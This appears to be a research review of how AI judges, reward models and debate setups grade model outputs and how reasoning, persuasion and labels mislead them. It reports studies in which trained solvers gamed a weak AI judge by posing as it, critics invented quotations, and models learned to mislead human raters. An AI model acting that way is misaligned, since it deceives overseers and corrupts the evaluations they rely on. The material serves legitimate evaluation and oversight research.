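The weak judges' results on HotpotQA were much the same as on Natural Questions, while agreement fell slightly for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1. The published row for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is best ignored because its pass rates and overconfidence figures are identical to those of Llama 3.1 8B and are inconsistent with its own agreement figures.

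### Reasoning from a stronger model

All the results above come from judging Qwen3-8B, the weakest of the four models that wrote answers. The next table shows agreement on Natural Questions for each of the four, again without the reasoning and then with it.

| Model that wrote the answer and reasoning | Judge: Qwen3-8B | Judge: GPT-4o | Judge: DeepSeek-V3.1 | Judge: Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
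| Qwen3-8B | 58.2% → 33.2% | 74.0% → 74.0% | 63.4% → 76.2% | 75.8% → 84.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57.8% → 39.2% | 73.6% → 70.2% | 62.8% → 61.8% | 77.2% → 77.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.6% → 41.2% | 74.6% → 72.0% | 64.0% → 67.4% | 73.0% → 70.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 75.8% → 50.6% | 88.0% → 51.6% | 80.4% → 49.0% | 90.0% → 55.8% |

Claude's gain disappears when a slightly larger model, DeepSeek-V3.1, writes the reasoning, and all the judges do badly. When it saw the reasoning, Claude accepted 63% of DeepSeek's wrong answers, up from 12%, and rejected more of the right ones. Tu and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek's reasoning looks plausible and well organized even when the answer is wrong.

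This is the paper's most important result for evaluators, who often have to grade models about as capable as the judge. A judge that handles a weak model's reasoning well may still fail on a strong model's. A team that plans to show reasoning to its judge should therefore first test the judge on right and wrong answers from a model at least as strong as the one being evaluated.

The size of the effect is less certain. In a separate experiment on Natural Questions, Tu and colleagues compared models judging their own answers straight after giving them with the same models acting as ordinary judges. Qwen3-8B got 36.6% of its answers right in this experiment. Reading its own reasoning barely changed its agreement as an ordinary judge (63.4% to 63.3%), while Qwen3-32B's agreement rose from 54.9% to 62.3%. Tu and colleagues don't explain why the results for the same models were so different in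 the main experiment.

The judges also had to answer immediately, whereas many current judges reason first. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) compares the two kinds and concludes that judges that reason first are better, so Tu and colleagues may have tested judges under the conditions in which they are easiest to mislead. But a judge that writes out its reasoning doesn't necessarily check anything. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) describes AI verifiers whose written checks mainly justified a verdict they seemed to have reached already. The lenient ones repeated wrong steps instead of recalculating them, and the harsh ones treated matters of style as errors.

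### Why plausible reasoning is weak evidence

One question was who the girl is in the video for Green Day's song "21 Guns". Qwen3-8B first placed the song on the wrong album. It then made up a story in which Amanda Kessel was a fan who took part in the video, affirmed that story, and gave her name as the answer. The correct answer was Lisa Stelly. Each step is consistent with the one before, so a judge without the correct answer that checks only for contradictions will find few.

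How much a judge should learn from reasoning r follows from Bayes' rule:

odds(right | r) = odds(right) × P(r | right) / P(r | wrong).

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a judge thinks an answer has a 50% chance of being right, and then reads a fluent explanation of it. If the model writes fluent explanations for 95% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones, the explanation should raise the judge's estimate only to 51%. If the judge mistakenly assumes that only 20% of wrong answers come with fluent explanations, it will raise its estimate to 83%. A stronger model probably writes fluently about nearly everything, so its fluency should affect the estimate even less.

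The changes in individual verdicts fit this account. On 34.0% of the questions in the main Natural Questions experiment, Qwen3-8B first rejected a wrong answer, then accepted it after reading the reasoning. Claude did this on only 0.6%, and on 16.6% it correctly rejected an answer it had first accepted.

Tu and colleagues then altered the reasoning but not the answers. To make the reasoning less fluent, they inserted four true but irrelevant statements. To make it less factual, they used false versions of these statements, such as that the Earth orbits the Sun in 100 days. When the statements came at the start of the reasoning, Qwen3-8B's pass rate dropped from 91.0% to 61.0% with the true ones and to 47.6% with the false ones. True statements at the end lowered it only to 86.0%.

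They infer that both fluency and factual accuracy influence judges. That seems right, but the strong judges didn't react sensibly. About 45% of the answers in this sample were right, yet DeepSeek-V3.1's pass rate fell from 24.4% to 1.0% when the true statements came first, so it rejected almost every right answer because of a few irrelevant statements. The effect of the false statements was also inconsistent. GPT-4o passed 18.4% of answers when none of the four statements was false, 7.8% when three were, and 23.4% when all four were. Because all the statements were unrelated to the question, the experiment also can't show whether judges notice a false step that matters.

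Agent evaluations face the same risk. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) found that unfaithful reasoning can raise the false-positive rates of AI judges that grade web agents.

### People reading a model's reasoning

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, ran a similar test on people. High-school graduates judged answers to maths, physics and chemistry problems from a competitive engineering entrance exam. Most of the graduates couldn't solve the problems themselves. Each person judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct verdict. Everyone saw the question and the answer, and the five groups of 25 differed in what else they saw.

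| Also shown | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| The full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| An argument that the answer is right | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, people who read the full reasoning accepted 15 percentage points more of the right answers and no more of the wrong ones. For the full reasoning, these figures don't support the researchers' claim that reasoning traces are "persuasive but not informative" and increase acceptance whether or not the answer is correct. That description better fits the one-sided argument, which resembles the "consultancy" arrangement in debate experiments.

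The study is too small to show whether reading the model's reasoning makes people more accurate. Each group gave about 200 verdicts, so the rise in accuracy from 53.8% to 60.4% could easily be chance. Still, the results don't suggest that reading the reasoning made people worse judges, although it made most of the AI judges worse.

People were poor at telling when the reasoning had helped them. They accepted 86.7% of the answers when they rated it helpful and 35.6% when they rated it unhelpful, but their verdicts were correct less often when they rated it helpful (55.8% versus 66.7%). The exploratory study *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found that people considered ChatGPT's explanations important for judging its reliability, yet they ended up agreeing with it in nine of the 13 cases where its answer was wrong.

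### Evidence the model didn't write

Judges gain much more from evidence from outside the model than from the model's reasoning. Kumar and colleagues had three AI judges check a set of claims with and without the source documents. The judges' balanced accuracy was 56.5% to 58.7% without the sources and 77.5% to 79.5% with them. The worst judge with the sources beat the best one without them by 19 points, although the most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest.

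In one example, a user asked about the average cost of adding a second floor to a house, and the assistant replied that the passages it had retrieved didn't contain enough information. A judge that saw only this answer found nothing wrong with it in three runs, since it looked like a sensible refusal to guess. When the judge could also read the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

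If the assistant had explained at length why its passages were no use, the judge would have had nothing to check the explanation against. The reasoning in Tu and colleagues' factual tests had a similar limitation, because the models wrote both the reasoning and the answer from memory. A model that misremembers a fact will often repeat the mistake in its reasoning. In agent evaluations, graders can check the reasoning against evidence such as a screenshot or a tool's output. Cui and colleagues' grader, which could inspect the computer directly, did slightly better when it didn't see the agent's plans.

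Mathematical reasoning is a partial exception, because a judge can recalculate each step without trusting the model. Tu and colleagues' judges mostly did not benefit from this on MATH500, perhaps because they had to answer immediately. Researchers have had more success with models trained to check reasoning.

### Reward models trained on answers and on steps

Developers use two main kinds of reward model for this, which *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) defines compactly. An outcome reward model estimates the probability that a solution's final answer is right,

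p = ORM(q, x),

where q is the problem and x is the whole solution. A process reward model estimates the probability that step t is right, given the problem and the earlier steps,

pₜ = PRM([q, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁], xₜ).

An outcome reward model is named for the labels in its training data, which mark whether each solution's final answer was right. The model still reads the reasoning, so it is quite different from a grader that sees only the final output.

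To compare whole solutions, a process reward model has to combine its step scores into one number. It can multiply them or take the lowest. If each score is the probability that a step is right given that all earlier steps are right, the product is the probability that every step is right. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) uses the product for some reward models and the minimum for others.

Multiplying the step scores can rank solutions differently than taking the minimum. Suppose one solution has 20 steps that each score 0.97, and another has four steps that score 0.99 and one that scores 0.60. The products are 0.54 and 0.58, so the short solution ranks higher despite its doubtful step. The minimums are 0.97 and 0.60, so the long one ranks higher.

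*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared reward models trained with each kind of feedback on GSM8K. It measured how often the final answer was wrong, and how often a solution with the right answer contained a wrong step. For example, one solution reached the right number of face masks after stating that "there are 2 days in a day".

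Their best system lowered the final-answer error rate from the previous best of 16.8% to 12.7%, and the reasoning error rate from 14.0% to 3.4%. It learned from human-written solutions and then from an outcome reward model, so these figures aren't evidence that step labels work better. In a direct comparison, outcome and process reward models performed similarly. A language model wrote 96 solutions to each problem, and choosing among them by majority vote gave 22.3% final-answer errors and 11.4% reasoning errors. Choosing with an outcome reward model reduced these to 14.8% and 4.4%, and choosing with a process reward model reduced them to 14.1% and 3.5%.

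The outcome reward model may have done so well because it had learned to check steps. Its predictions agreed with the step labels 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a correct step is easier for a model than working out the answer. They warn that this may not hold in domains other than maths, where bad behaviour can produce a highly rated outcome.

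In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues found a clearer advantage for step labels on harder problems. Their training set had about 800,000 step labels across 75,000 solutions. People labeled the steps and, for most solutions, stopped at the first mistake. A process reward model trained on these labels chose a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 problems from the MATH dataset. On 234 questions from recent exams, with 100 solutions to choose from, it was correct 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for an outcome reward model and 61.3% for majority vote.

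Majority vote is the most relevant comparison because it ignores the reasoning and counts only final answers. Reading the reasoning with a well-trained process reward model therefore added nearly 12 points over majority vote, while the outcome reward model added only 2.5.

Lightman and colleagues acknowledge that their two reward models were trained on different solutions, so they ran a smaller experiment in which every reward model was trained on the same ones and the large process reward model supplied the labels. Reward models trained on step labels still did better at every amount of data. Outcome labels worked better when they came from the large reward model than from an answer key, which also credits right answers reached by bad reasoning. Lightman and colleagues think Uesato and colleagues found little difference between step and outcome labels because of the amount of data they used,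 since a small set of step labels performs about as well as a large set of outcome labels.

### Later work on reward models

Step labels are expensive when people write them, so later researchers have looked for other ways to produce them. One method has a model finish the solution many times from a given step, then scores the step by how often the completions reach the known answer. *LeanPRM* (2026) instead gets its labels from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, and uses them to train a verifier that reads proofs written in ordinary language.

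Scoring steps still seems to help. *Skill-Targeted Adaptive Training* (2025) used one reward model to identify problems that were difficult for a model, scoring either individual steps or whole solutions. With step scoring, 70% of the problems it flagged were difficult, compared with 54% with whole-solution scoring, and it found about the same share of the difficult problems. But step and outcome labels also work well together. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), adding outcome labels to an existing reward model raised its average accuracy at picking solutions on MATH500 from 72.1% to 73.4%, and the paper's own method of combining the labels reached 74.4%.

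These gains are much smaller than the advantage Lightman and colleagues found over the outcome reward model, and they come mostly from familiar maths problems. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites evidence that process reward models typically failed on problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH, and that they did worse than ordinary language models prompted to criticize each step. This fits Mohammadi's finding that a judge caught far more faults in customer-support runs when it was instructed to check every step.

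### Picking the best answer and grading one answer

Reasoning helps a reward model choose between solutions but misleads an AI judge. The two jobs differ in ways that mean persuasion reduces the reward model's accuracy much less.

A reward model only has to rank several attempts at the same problem. If fluent reasoning adds 0.3 to every score, the ranking stays the same, but a judge with a pass mark of 0.5 would start passing answers that deserved only 0.2. Fluency can still mislead a reward model when some attempts are more fluent than others.

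Mistakes also have opposite effects on the reported score. When a reward model accepts a persuasive wrong solution, the score goes down because the answer key marks that solution wrong, but when a judge accepts it, the score goes up. Researchers who test reward models this way will therefore notice this weakness, while an evaluator whose judge has it may think the model being evaluated has improved.

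The training data matters too. The people who labelled steps for Lightman and colleagues knew the final answers, and those who did so for Uesato and colleagues had full reference solutions. The reward models therefore learned from people who had some protection against plausible mistakes. Tu and colleagues' judges had no such training for the task and no reference answer. If an evaluator has a reference answer, the judge can compare the model's answer with it and has little need for the reasoning, at least when the score is only supposed to measure correctness. (Reading the reasoning to detect misbehaviour is a different use.)

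The reward model loses much of its protection when developers use it to train another model, because that model can learn to produce whatever scores well. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that a process reward model is still a learned judge, and that a model can game its step scores much as it could game a learned outcome score.

*Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (Xu, Pei and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that scores only the parts of a model's reasoning that it can check by fixed rules, such as an equation, a citation or the recorded test results for a version of some code, so rewriting the surrounding explanation doesn't change the score. A small Qwen model trained with these checks and the usual outcome rewards answered 60.18% of HotpotQA questions correctly, compared with 57.73% for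 one trained on outcomes alone. Checks like these let an evaluator use the reasoning without having to decide how convincing it sounds, but a correct equation doesn't prove that the final answer is right, and much of an agent's reasoning contains nothing that a fixed rule can check.

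## What debate experiments show about judges who see only arguments

A judge who can't tell whether a model's account is sound could get help from a second model that argues against it. In debate, two models defend opposite answers, and a judge who knows less than they do picks the answer to accept. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this in 2018 as a way to train AI systems that people can't supervise directly. They hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than refuting a lie.

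### What the judge in a debate sees

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used questions about science-fiction stories of roughly 7,000 tokens. Each question had a right answer and a tempting wrong one. Only the debaters, not the judge, could read the story. In each of three rounds, each debater wrote up to 150 words.

The judge received:

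- the question and both answers;
- the debaters' arguments, at most 900 words in total;
- a label on each quotation, showing whether a program had found those exact words in the story.

The judge did not see the story, the debaters' instructions, or the private scratchpads where they planned their arguments. So v kept only the arguments and the labels from the record. A verified quotation could still mislead out of context, but the other debater could point this out.

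Experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, which Michael, Mahdi and colleagues introduced in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). In consultancy, a single model argues for one answer, and the judge can question it. The experimenters make the model argue for the wrong answer half the time.

### The first experiments with language models

The table shows how often Khan and colleagues' judges chose the right answer. The figure for people who read the story comes from an earlier study of the same questions.

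| Judge | No arguments | Consultancy | Debate | Reading the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | 89% |
| AI judge | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |

They also made the arguments more persuasive, for instance by generating up to 16 versions and keeping the one that another model rated most likely to persuade a judge. This made judges more accurate in debates but less accurate in consultancies. When people judged a debate wrongly, it was usually because the debater with the right answer had chosen poor quotations. When they judged a consultancy wrongly, they had usually failed to get the key quotations from a consultant defending the wrong answer.

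*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this holds when the judge has all the evidence. The nine tasks included maths, logic, science and questions about images. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the debater, and four AI models of equal or lower ability were the judges. Debate beat consultancy on every task. But debate clearly beat giving the judge no arguments only when the judge couldn't see the source text, and it never beat letting the judge read that text. On the other tasks, debate had a small advantage over no arguments or none.

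Consultancy may be too easy to beat, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the consultant argues for the right answer on a share p of questions, and the judge believes it with probability a when it is right and b when it is wrong. The judge's accuracy is then

p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − b).

*Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk about this research, describes an AI judge that agreed with the consultant about 90% of the time. If a judge agreed at that rate whether the consultant was right or wrong, it would score 50% with a consultant that was right half the time and 74% with one that was right 80% of the time, without being any better at recognizing mistakes. The usual design, in which the consultant is right half the time, therefore underestimates how often a judge would be right in practice. It is still a fair test of whether the judge can tell right from wrong, because the score equals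 balanced accuracy, the average of the judge's accuracy when the consultant is right and when it is wrong.

Kenton and colleagues also let the consultant choose which answer to argue for. The judge was then equally convinced by right and wrong choices, so its verdicts were almost useless for telling whether an answer was correct. When an opponent argued against the chosen answer, the judge was slightly less accurate if that answer was right and much more accurate if it was wrong.

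### Results with newer models

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, removed the forced lying. A stronger model writes a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and argues for it, and the same model, in a second role as critic, can agree or disagree. A weaker judge sees the problem, the solution and the arguments. The judge's score is macro-F1, which averages how well it identifies right solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones.

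The last two columns show how often the judge did some checking of its own, among verdicts that turned out to be correct.

| Stronger model and judge | Gain from debate over consultancy | Checking in consultancy | Checking in debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
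| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

The gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points under a simpler judge prompt. In the three pairs that benefited, the critic was better than the unaided judge at recognizing wrong solutions, and the judge checked what the critic wrote. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarize the critic's objections instead of testing them. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but an evaluator can easily check whether both conditions hold before adding a critic.

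People also seem to benefit from debate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides of questions about obscure technologies, and chose judges so that about half began with a mistaken belief about the topic. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, but went from 51% to 49% after a consultancy. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because 57.6% is consistent with 53 right answers from 92 people, when guessing would give 46, and the debate group started ten points lower than the consultancy group, so it had more room to improve. Pooling the verdicts of several people, weighted by their confidence, gave 65% accuracy.

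AI judges had mixed results on the same questions. GPT-5.2 rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72% to 48%.

The difference between the two studies probably comes from what the judge could check. Elasky and colleagues' judges could trace a program or compare a rule with the puzzle's examples. Carro and colleagues' judges had two confident accounts of the history of supersonic aircraft, without verified quotations, and could test them only against their own memory. So with stronger models, debate has kept its advantage over consultancy where the judge can check the arguments, but the advantage is uncertain where the judge can't.

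### Training a model on the judge's approval

The experiments so far used models without further training. Developers also train models on judges' verdicts, which rewards models for arguments the judge will accept.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that training on human approval can make people worse at evaluating a model, because the model learns to persuade them even when it is wrong. When they instead rewarded the model only for correct answers and working programs, correctness rose, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On reading-comprehension questions, the model's explanations were often so unconvincing that evaluators marked themselves as unsure. Depending on what the developer rewarded, a model may therefore argue persuasively for a wrong answer or poorly for a right one.

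Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) found a similar result with an AI judge in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a Gemini model to solve competition-style maths problems, using a weaker Gemini model's verdicts as the reward. The judge read the solution but not the solver's hidden chain of thought. During training, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. The solver began to insert comments in which it posed as the judge, and by 60% of the way through training, almost every solution contained them.

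They then added a critic and rewarded it whenever the judge rejected the solution. The judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when an answer key supplied the reward, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. Accuracy also didn't collapse after the peak, which matters more than the two extra points because a developer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

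The critic also needed limits. In early runs with no word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, so the researchers capped critiques at 150 words. When they weakened the judge, the critic began inventing quotations from the solution, which a quotation checker like Khan and colleagues' would have caught.

A critic can also help a model improve while making its grades less accurate. In *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy*, a critic learned to condemn every maths solution in harsh language. One version of the critic agreed with the solution at first and denounced it only in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply. The weak judge rejected more and more correct solutions, yet the solver kept improving. A developer might accept this, but an evaluator who published the judge's verdicts would have reported that the model was getting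 worse.

Another approach is to train models to write solutions that are easy to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained three kinds of model in turn:

1. A small verifier learns to predict whether a solution is correct.
2. A "helpful" prover learns to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts.
3. A "sneaky" prover learns to write incorrect solutions that fool it.

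Over successive rounds, the verifier became harder to fool. People checking solutions under time pressure became more accurate on the helpful prover's work and less accurate on the sneaky prover's. The method is promising for a developer who controls which prover to release, but it doesn't help a grader who has only a clear, well-organized solution and must decide which kind of prover wrote it.

### How far a chain of thought resembles consultancy

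A grader who reads an answer along with its chain of thought is much like a judge in a consultancy, because both see only one model's account and nobody disputes it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) makes a similar comparison for anyone deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer.

Khan and colleagues' judges were less accurate when consultants were more persuasive, just as the strongest model's reasoning did the most harm to the judges in Tu and colleagues' tests. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), when people were initially unsure, AI models persuaded them of false claims as easily as true ones. Arguing for the truth also helped AI models less than it helped human persuaders.

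But a consultant has instructions to persuade, and a model working through a problem usually doesn't, so it may write down doubts and abandoned attempts that a consultant would leave out. The closest thing to a chain of thought in the debate experiments was the private scratchpad. The judges never saw it, so these experiments can't show whether reading it would have helped. Kenton and colleagues' 2026 experiments, in which some solvers were told to give wrong answers, hint that it might. Early in training, one of these solvers wrote "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". A grader would learn a great deal from a slip like that, which a practised consultant wouldn't make.

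In another respect, a chain of thought is worse than Khan and colleagues' consultancies. Their consultants supplied verified quotations and answered questions, and human judges were more accurate than with no arguments, even though half the consultants defended the wrong answer. Reasoning that a model writes from memory has no verified quotations, and the grader usually can't question the model.

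The comparison is therefore closest when the developer has rewarded a model for impressing a judge with its reasoning. For other models, the consultancy results don't predict how much harm the reasoning will do.

### Opponents, evidence and shorter texts

Access to the evidence helped judges most in both 2024 studies, so if a grader can read the source or open the delivered file, the evaluator should let it do so before arranging any arguments. Debate makes more sense when the evidence is too long for the judge to read, such as a million-token record, because the debaters have a reason to find the passages that matter.

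However, a judge that can check a few facts can be easier to mislead than one that can check none. *Limited verification can hurt debate oversight* tested this with debates about fictional countries that the judge knew nothing about. The judge could ask a fact-checking model a set number of yes-or-no questions. With no questions, the dishonest debater won 1.9% of debates before the larger judge. This rose to 9.4% with two questions and fell to 5.3% with five. With twenty, the dishonest debater won none of 39 debates, but it would have been expected to win fewer than one at the no-question rate.

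Sometimes the fact-checker wrongly rejected a true statement by the honest debater, which made that debater look unreliable. At other times the judge confirmed a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater and then trusted the rest of its claims. The experiments used small models and toy worlds, but people make the second mistake too. Someone grading an agent could easily make it, for example by confirming that a file exists and concluding that its contents are right.

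If the grader already has the evidence, a single critique seems to be enough. Elasky and colleagues removed the rebuttals from their debates, and in the three pairs that benefited, the judge reached the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time. Running two independent consultants instead of one did not produce the same gain on the programming problems, so the benefit came from the critic's scrutiny, not the extra computation. For agent evaluations, this suggests giving a critic the full record and asking it to identify the steps most likely to be wrong, so the judge can look them up. These results come from code and logic puzzles, and long agent runs would need separate tests.

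There is less direct evidence for shortening the text. Researchers have mostly used word limits to stop models from winning just by writing more, and Kenton and colleagues warn that a tight limit can prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error.

A short debate can still mislead its judges. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge debates about detective stories with known culprits. They rewrote one side's arguments to add jargon, logical fallacies, extra length or repeated appeals to an early impression, and left the other side's unchanged. The rewriting moved verdicts towards the altered side by 8.6 percentage points, whether or not that side was accusing the real culprit.

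The researchers kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one AI model, so ordinary rhetoric would probably have a smaller effect. If both debaters used the same tricks, the effects might also cancel out. A chain of thought has no opponent, so an evaluator who shows one to a judge needs another way to correct for its style.

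## Whether graders reward the scaffold instead of the work

If style can sway graders, signs of effort might too. Graders might give work higher marks because the log is long, the agent made many tool calls or the scaffold ran a dozen sub-agents. People seem to have this bias. *Struggle Premium* (2026), a study of how people value creative work, found broad support for an "effort heuristic", and videos of the process and records of the time it took had a strong influence.

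### Holding the work fixed

Extra effort often improves a model's work, so higher marks for an elaborate scaffold don't prove bias. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), raising one model's reasoning effort lifted its average score from 0.790 to 0.934 of full marks. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) found that strongly urging models to make an effort produced essays that were about 17 words longer and more coherent. A judge that preferred those essays could have been rewarding the length or the coherence.

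This overlap can also hide a bias from an evaluator who checks a judge against known answers. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) studied judges that compare answers about images and tend to favour the more informative one. These judges were right more than 65% of the time when the more informative answer was the wrong choice in 32% of pairs, but did only slightly better than chance when it was the wrong choice in half of them.

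A clean test holds the output fixed. The evaluator gives a grader the same finished work y under two views, v₁ and v₂, which differ only in the visible process or its label, and averages

grade(y, v₁) − grade(y, v₂)

over many outputs. The extra material should contain no evidence about quality, since a grader who sees that an agent copied its answer may be right to change the grade. Repeated steps or a randomly assigned label would work. It also helps to report right and wrong outputs separately. Useful evidence should raise the grades of right outputs and lower those of wrong ones, whereas an effort bias should raise both.

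Researchers have varied authors' names, answer length and agents' closing messages, but have hardly ever run this test on scaffolds. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) came closest. Li showed three AI judges patches by 21 coding agents for 100 bugs from SWE-bench Verified. The judges saw each patch in three ways: alone, with the agent's own closing message, and with a message the same agent had written about a different bug. Li predicted that the agent's own message would make judges accept more wrong patches. The table shows what changed, in percentage points, when Li added that message.

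| Judge | Wrong patches accepted | 95% interval | Right patches accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | −1.47 | −4.16 to +0.99 | −0.47 |
| GPT-5 mini | −0.49 | −2.84 to +1.67 | −0.39 |
| GPT-6 Sol | +0.61 | −1.83 to +3.51 | −0.39 |

None of these changes is distinguishable from zero, and the intervals make a large average effect unlikely. The message about a different bug also made hardly any difference, which suggests the judges mostly ignored the messages.

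This is good evidence about closing messages on code, but weaker evidence about scaffolds. All 21 agents used the same minimal scaffold, and a closing message is a small part of a long record. A patch is also unusually easy to inspect. Judges of agents that operate a computer have to piece together what happened from screenshots, and *OSReward* (2026) found that their verdicts depended far more on the agent's own narrative. These judges wrongly accepted runs three times as often as they wrongly rejected them. *Gaming the Judge* found that invented progress misled judges more than a competent tone did, so false claims about the work may be a bigger danger than signs of effort.

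### Author labels

The best-documented bias of this kind concerns who supposedly wrote the work. *The Silent Judge* (Mari Oriyad, Rohban and Soleymani, 2025) tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 100 pairs of explanations of factual topics and 100 pairs of short stories, with invented labels for the source of each answer. Both judges favoured answers attributed to experts over those attributed to other people, people over language models, and language models over unknown sources. They almost never mentioned the labels when explaining their choices.

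Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, extended the test to six judges. They labelled one answer as human and the other as a language model's, then swapped the labels. A 6-point shift means, for example, that a judge picks the first answer in 56 of 100 pairs when it is labelled human and in 50 when it is labelled as a model's. On factual questions, the shift was 6 or 7 points for GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3 70B. On stories, it ranged from 7 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 45 for Gemma 3 27B. Swapping the labels "expert" and "unknown" on factual questions shifted GPT-4o's choices by 18 points.

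A 6-point shift is only six pairs, so it would mean little for one judge, but every judge shifted in the same direction. No judge mentioned the human and language-model labels in more than 2% of its explanations.

Reading a judge's explanations would not have exposed this bias, and it could raise false alarms. Qwen3-235B mentioned an author's ethnicity in 46% of its explanations on factual questions, but swapping the ethnicity labels shifted its choices by only 3 points.

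Brand names can matter more than these general labels. *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025) found that the label "Claude" raised scores and "Gemini" lowered them, regardless of the text's actual author. False labels shifted overall preferences by up to 50 percentage points, but they shifted ratings of specific qualities, such as coherence, by at most 12. Asking graders to rate specific qualities may therefore reduce the influence of labels.

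The average effect may be smaller in recent judges. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) put the label in the filename of 90 texts and had each judge score every text 12 times under each label. The judges' consistent preference for human authors was small, but the label's effect also varied from document to document, often by more than that preference. A label can therefore distort individual grades considerably even when its average effect is small.

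These labels all describe an author. "Expert" is probably the closest to a scaffold's reputation, but it suggests knowledge more than effort. A direct test would be to give two graders the same patch, labeled "written in one attempt" for one and "written by a team of twelve agents" for the other.

### Longer answers and extra tool calls

*BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) proposes a good test for agents, which adds repeated steps to a correct run and counts how often a judge prefers the longer version. But the paper reports results only for ordinary text, where a small Qwen model compared answers with copies padded with repeated sentences. The model preferred the padded copy in 7.5% of comparisons in English, 17.5% in Arabic and Swahili, and 25% in Hindi.

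Each figure rests on 40 comparisons, from ten answers per language, two amounts of padding and two orders of presentation. The judge preferred padding three times in English and ten times in Hindi, so even a small model usually rejected it. But repeated sentences are easy to spot, and a scaffold's unnecessary steps may look much more like useful work.

*Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes an "Effort Bias" in judges that compare two agent runs. When a task didn't call for tools, judges often marked down a direct answer and rewarded an agent that made unnecessary tool calls. When a tool call had failed, they tended to reward even an identical retry. Length probably doesn't explain the bias in the tasks without useful tools, because the better runs averaged 1,363 tokens and the worse runs 1,358.

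This is the most direct claim that judges reward agents' visible effort, but Wang and colleagues don't report how often judges did so. The judges were right on about 50% to 76% of these pairs. The worse runs had several kinds of fault, most often invented tool use, so many of the judges' errors may have had nothing to do with effort.

Some evidence also counts against a general preference for long runs. *Let's Think in Two Steps* (2025) found that AI judges tended to be more accurate on longer runs by computer-using agents. In long runs, the agent had usually drifted away from its task, which made the failure easier to see. Judges who mistook length for diligence should have done worse on these runs. But the study compared different runs, so it can't isolate the effect of length.

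Developers may use their own model as agent and judge, so a judge's preference for its own model's work could be mistaken for a scaffold effect. Li found little sign of this self-preference in judgments of web agents. Only three of 14 comparisons of judges with agents from the same model family showed a statistically significant difference. One Claude judge accepted 5.7 percentage points more of Claude's failed runs than of other agents' failed runs on the same tasks, while a Llama judge accepted 7.9 points fewer of Llama's.

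### Better-looking mistakes

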